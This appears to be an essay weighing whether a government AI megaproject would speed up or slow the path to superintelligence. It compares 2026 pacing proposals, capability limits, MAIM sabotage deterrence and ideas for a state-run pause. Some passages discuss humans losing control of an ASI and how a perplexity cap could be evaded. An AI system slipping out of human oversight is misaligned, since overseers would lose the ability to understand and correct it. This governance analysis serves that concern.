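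In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). The case for racing assumes that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the ASI, and of undermining liberal democracy.

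They describe the situation as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. For example, suppose a government values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

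If the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 50%. If the government became more afraid of losing control of its own ASI and valued racing alone at 1 instead of 3, it would hold back whenever p was above 25%.

But if it valued racing alone at 5, it would race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. So the argument depends on how dangerous governments think winning would be. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Neither response suggests a government that fears winning.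 But the two countries agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards the trust Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

Katzke and Futerman's two assumptions don't specify when ASI would arrive, and the dilemma would be the same in 2029 or 2049. Timing still matters in practice because governments need time to learn how to check that a rival is holding back. A megaproject would use up that time and be a large, public sign that the United States had decided to race.

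A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues. War would slow AI for everyone by cutting off the supply of chips, but alignment research probably wouldn't benefit from the extra time, because governments at war tend to accept risks they would refuse in peacetime.

Rivals might also attack the project instead of trying to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for instance through cyberattacks, so if each major power knows that the others could disable a project that threatened them, each has little reason to start one. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence and says it is not calling for attacks on data centres.

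Their argument doesn't depend on a particular date for superintelligence, and they expect this kind of deterrence to exist soon. But a rival needs time to notice a project, decide that it is dangerous and act. Three years of building gigawatt data centres would give the rival plenty of time. A project that quietly pooled existing chips in a few months would give it much less. Spreading the work over many sites would also make sabotage harder.

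A successful attack could easily undo the acceleration, since the data-centre repairs that Harris and Harris describe would take at least as much time as the whole project would save. If deterrence worked as intended, no country would take the final steps towards superintelligence alone, and alignment researchers might get years to do their work.

### How the 2026 calls to slow down compare

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it for alignment. Berg and Ho thought a megaproject would save about that much time, though they counted years of compute growth. A more realistic gain of half a year would still cancel a quarter to half of the time Amodei asks for.

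So far, companies' voluntary delays have lasted weeks. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This work was useful, but most of it probably had more to do with keeping intruders out than with making models trustworthy. Offsetting a megaproject's half-year acceleration would take about four such delays, and the other leading companies would have to wait too.

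Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it.

A developer that produced two generations of models a year would spend at most 28 days a year waiting under Anthropic's rule, or four to six months under the longer one. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Still, a 90-day rule that bound every developer could restore much of the time lost to a megaproject, and would do so every year.

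Critics think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts doubt it would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, and asks whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

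OpenAI's proposals limit capability instead of setting a delay. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a capability level they won't exceed until they can monitor AI better. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

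| Model or range | Log perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Strong effects on cybersecurity and mathematics appear | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 |
| Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 |

The last row isn't the limit he wants. He hasn't proposed a number or a starting date, and he doesn't know what the new abilities would be.

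Under a limit like this, a megaproject could bring AGI forward only by using its compute to solve monitoring sooner, so the fastest way to AGI would be to do the safety work first. Suppose developers would reach the limit in January 2030 but wouldn't have good enough monitoring until January 2031. A project that reached the limit six months early would wait eighteen months instead of twelve.

The limit would be hard to enforce. Each company tests its models on different data, and OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its private code, so outsiders can't check them. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more powerful.

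Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman went further and called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set threshold. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. In that case, extra years of alignment research wouldn't be enough by themselves. InfoCom points out that they don't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

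### Could state control be used to pause?

A government in charge of the country's frontier compute could order a pause, which companies can't impose on each other. OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors by pausing its own training in the autumn, and that it couldn't tell whether they were following comparable standards. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki had already written in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling when necessary but couldn't solve the problem alone.

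The idea of using a state project to slow AI development is older than the 2024 call for a race. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

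But a project's founders choose its leaders and its purpose. A government that had spent $130 billion a year to win a race would find it hard to stop just before the end, especially if the danger was still uncertain. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. It began largely out of fear of a German bomb, and by the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but nearly everyone else stayed and tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

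A pause would also need to cover more than the main training runs. Suppose a project stopped training and improving its models for a year but kept adding chips at 2.5x a year. At the rates of progress used earlier, the new chips would provide ln(2.5) / ln(12), or 0.37 years, of progress once training resumed, so the pause would delay AGI by less than eight months. The delay would be even shorter if researchers also kept improving their training methods. However, the project could use all those chips for alignment work during the pause.

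A leader could instead use its position to stop everyone else. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn about three ways the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning their AI chips. This would give the leader as much time as it wanted, but destroying chips in another country would be an act of war, and the rivals *Superintelligence Strategy* describes would have strong reason to strike first.

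Congress could slow American companies down without a megaproject by writing limits, waiting periods and inspections into law and leaving the companies separate, as Amodei proposes. He says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so Congress could also help by permitting them. These measures would give researchers time without creating a megaproject that could reduce that time by accelerating AI development.

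Neither a law nor a national project binds China. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would run together. If China were a member, neither side would need a lead over the other, and the partners could slow down for as long as they agreed to. But they would have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres, and each would want proof that the other had no second project elsewhere.
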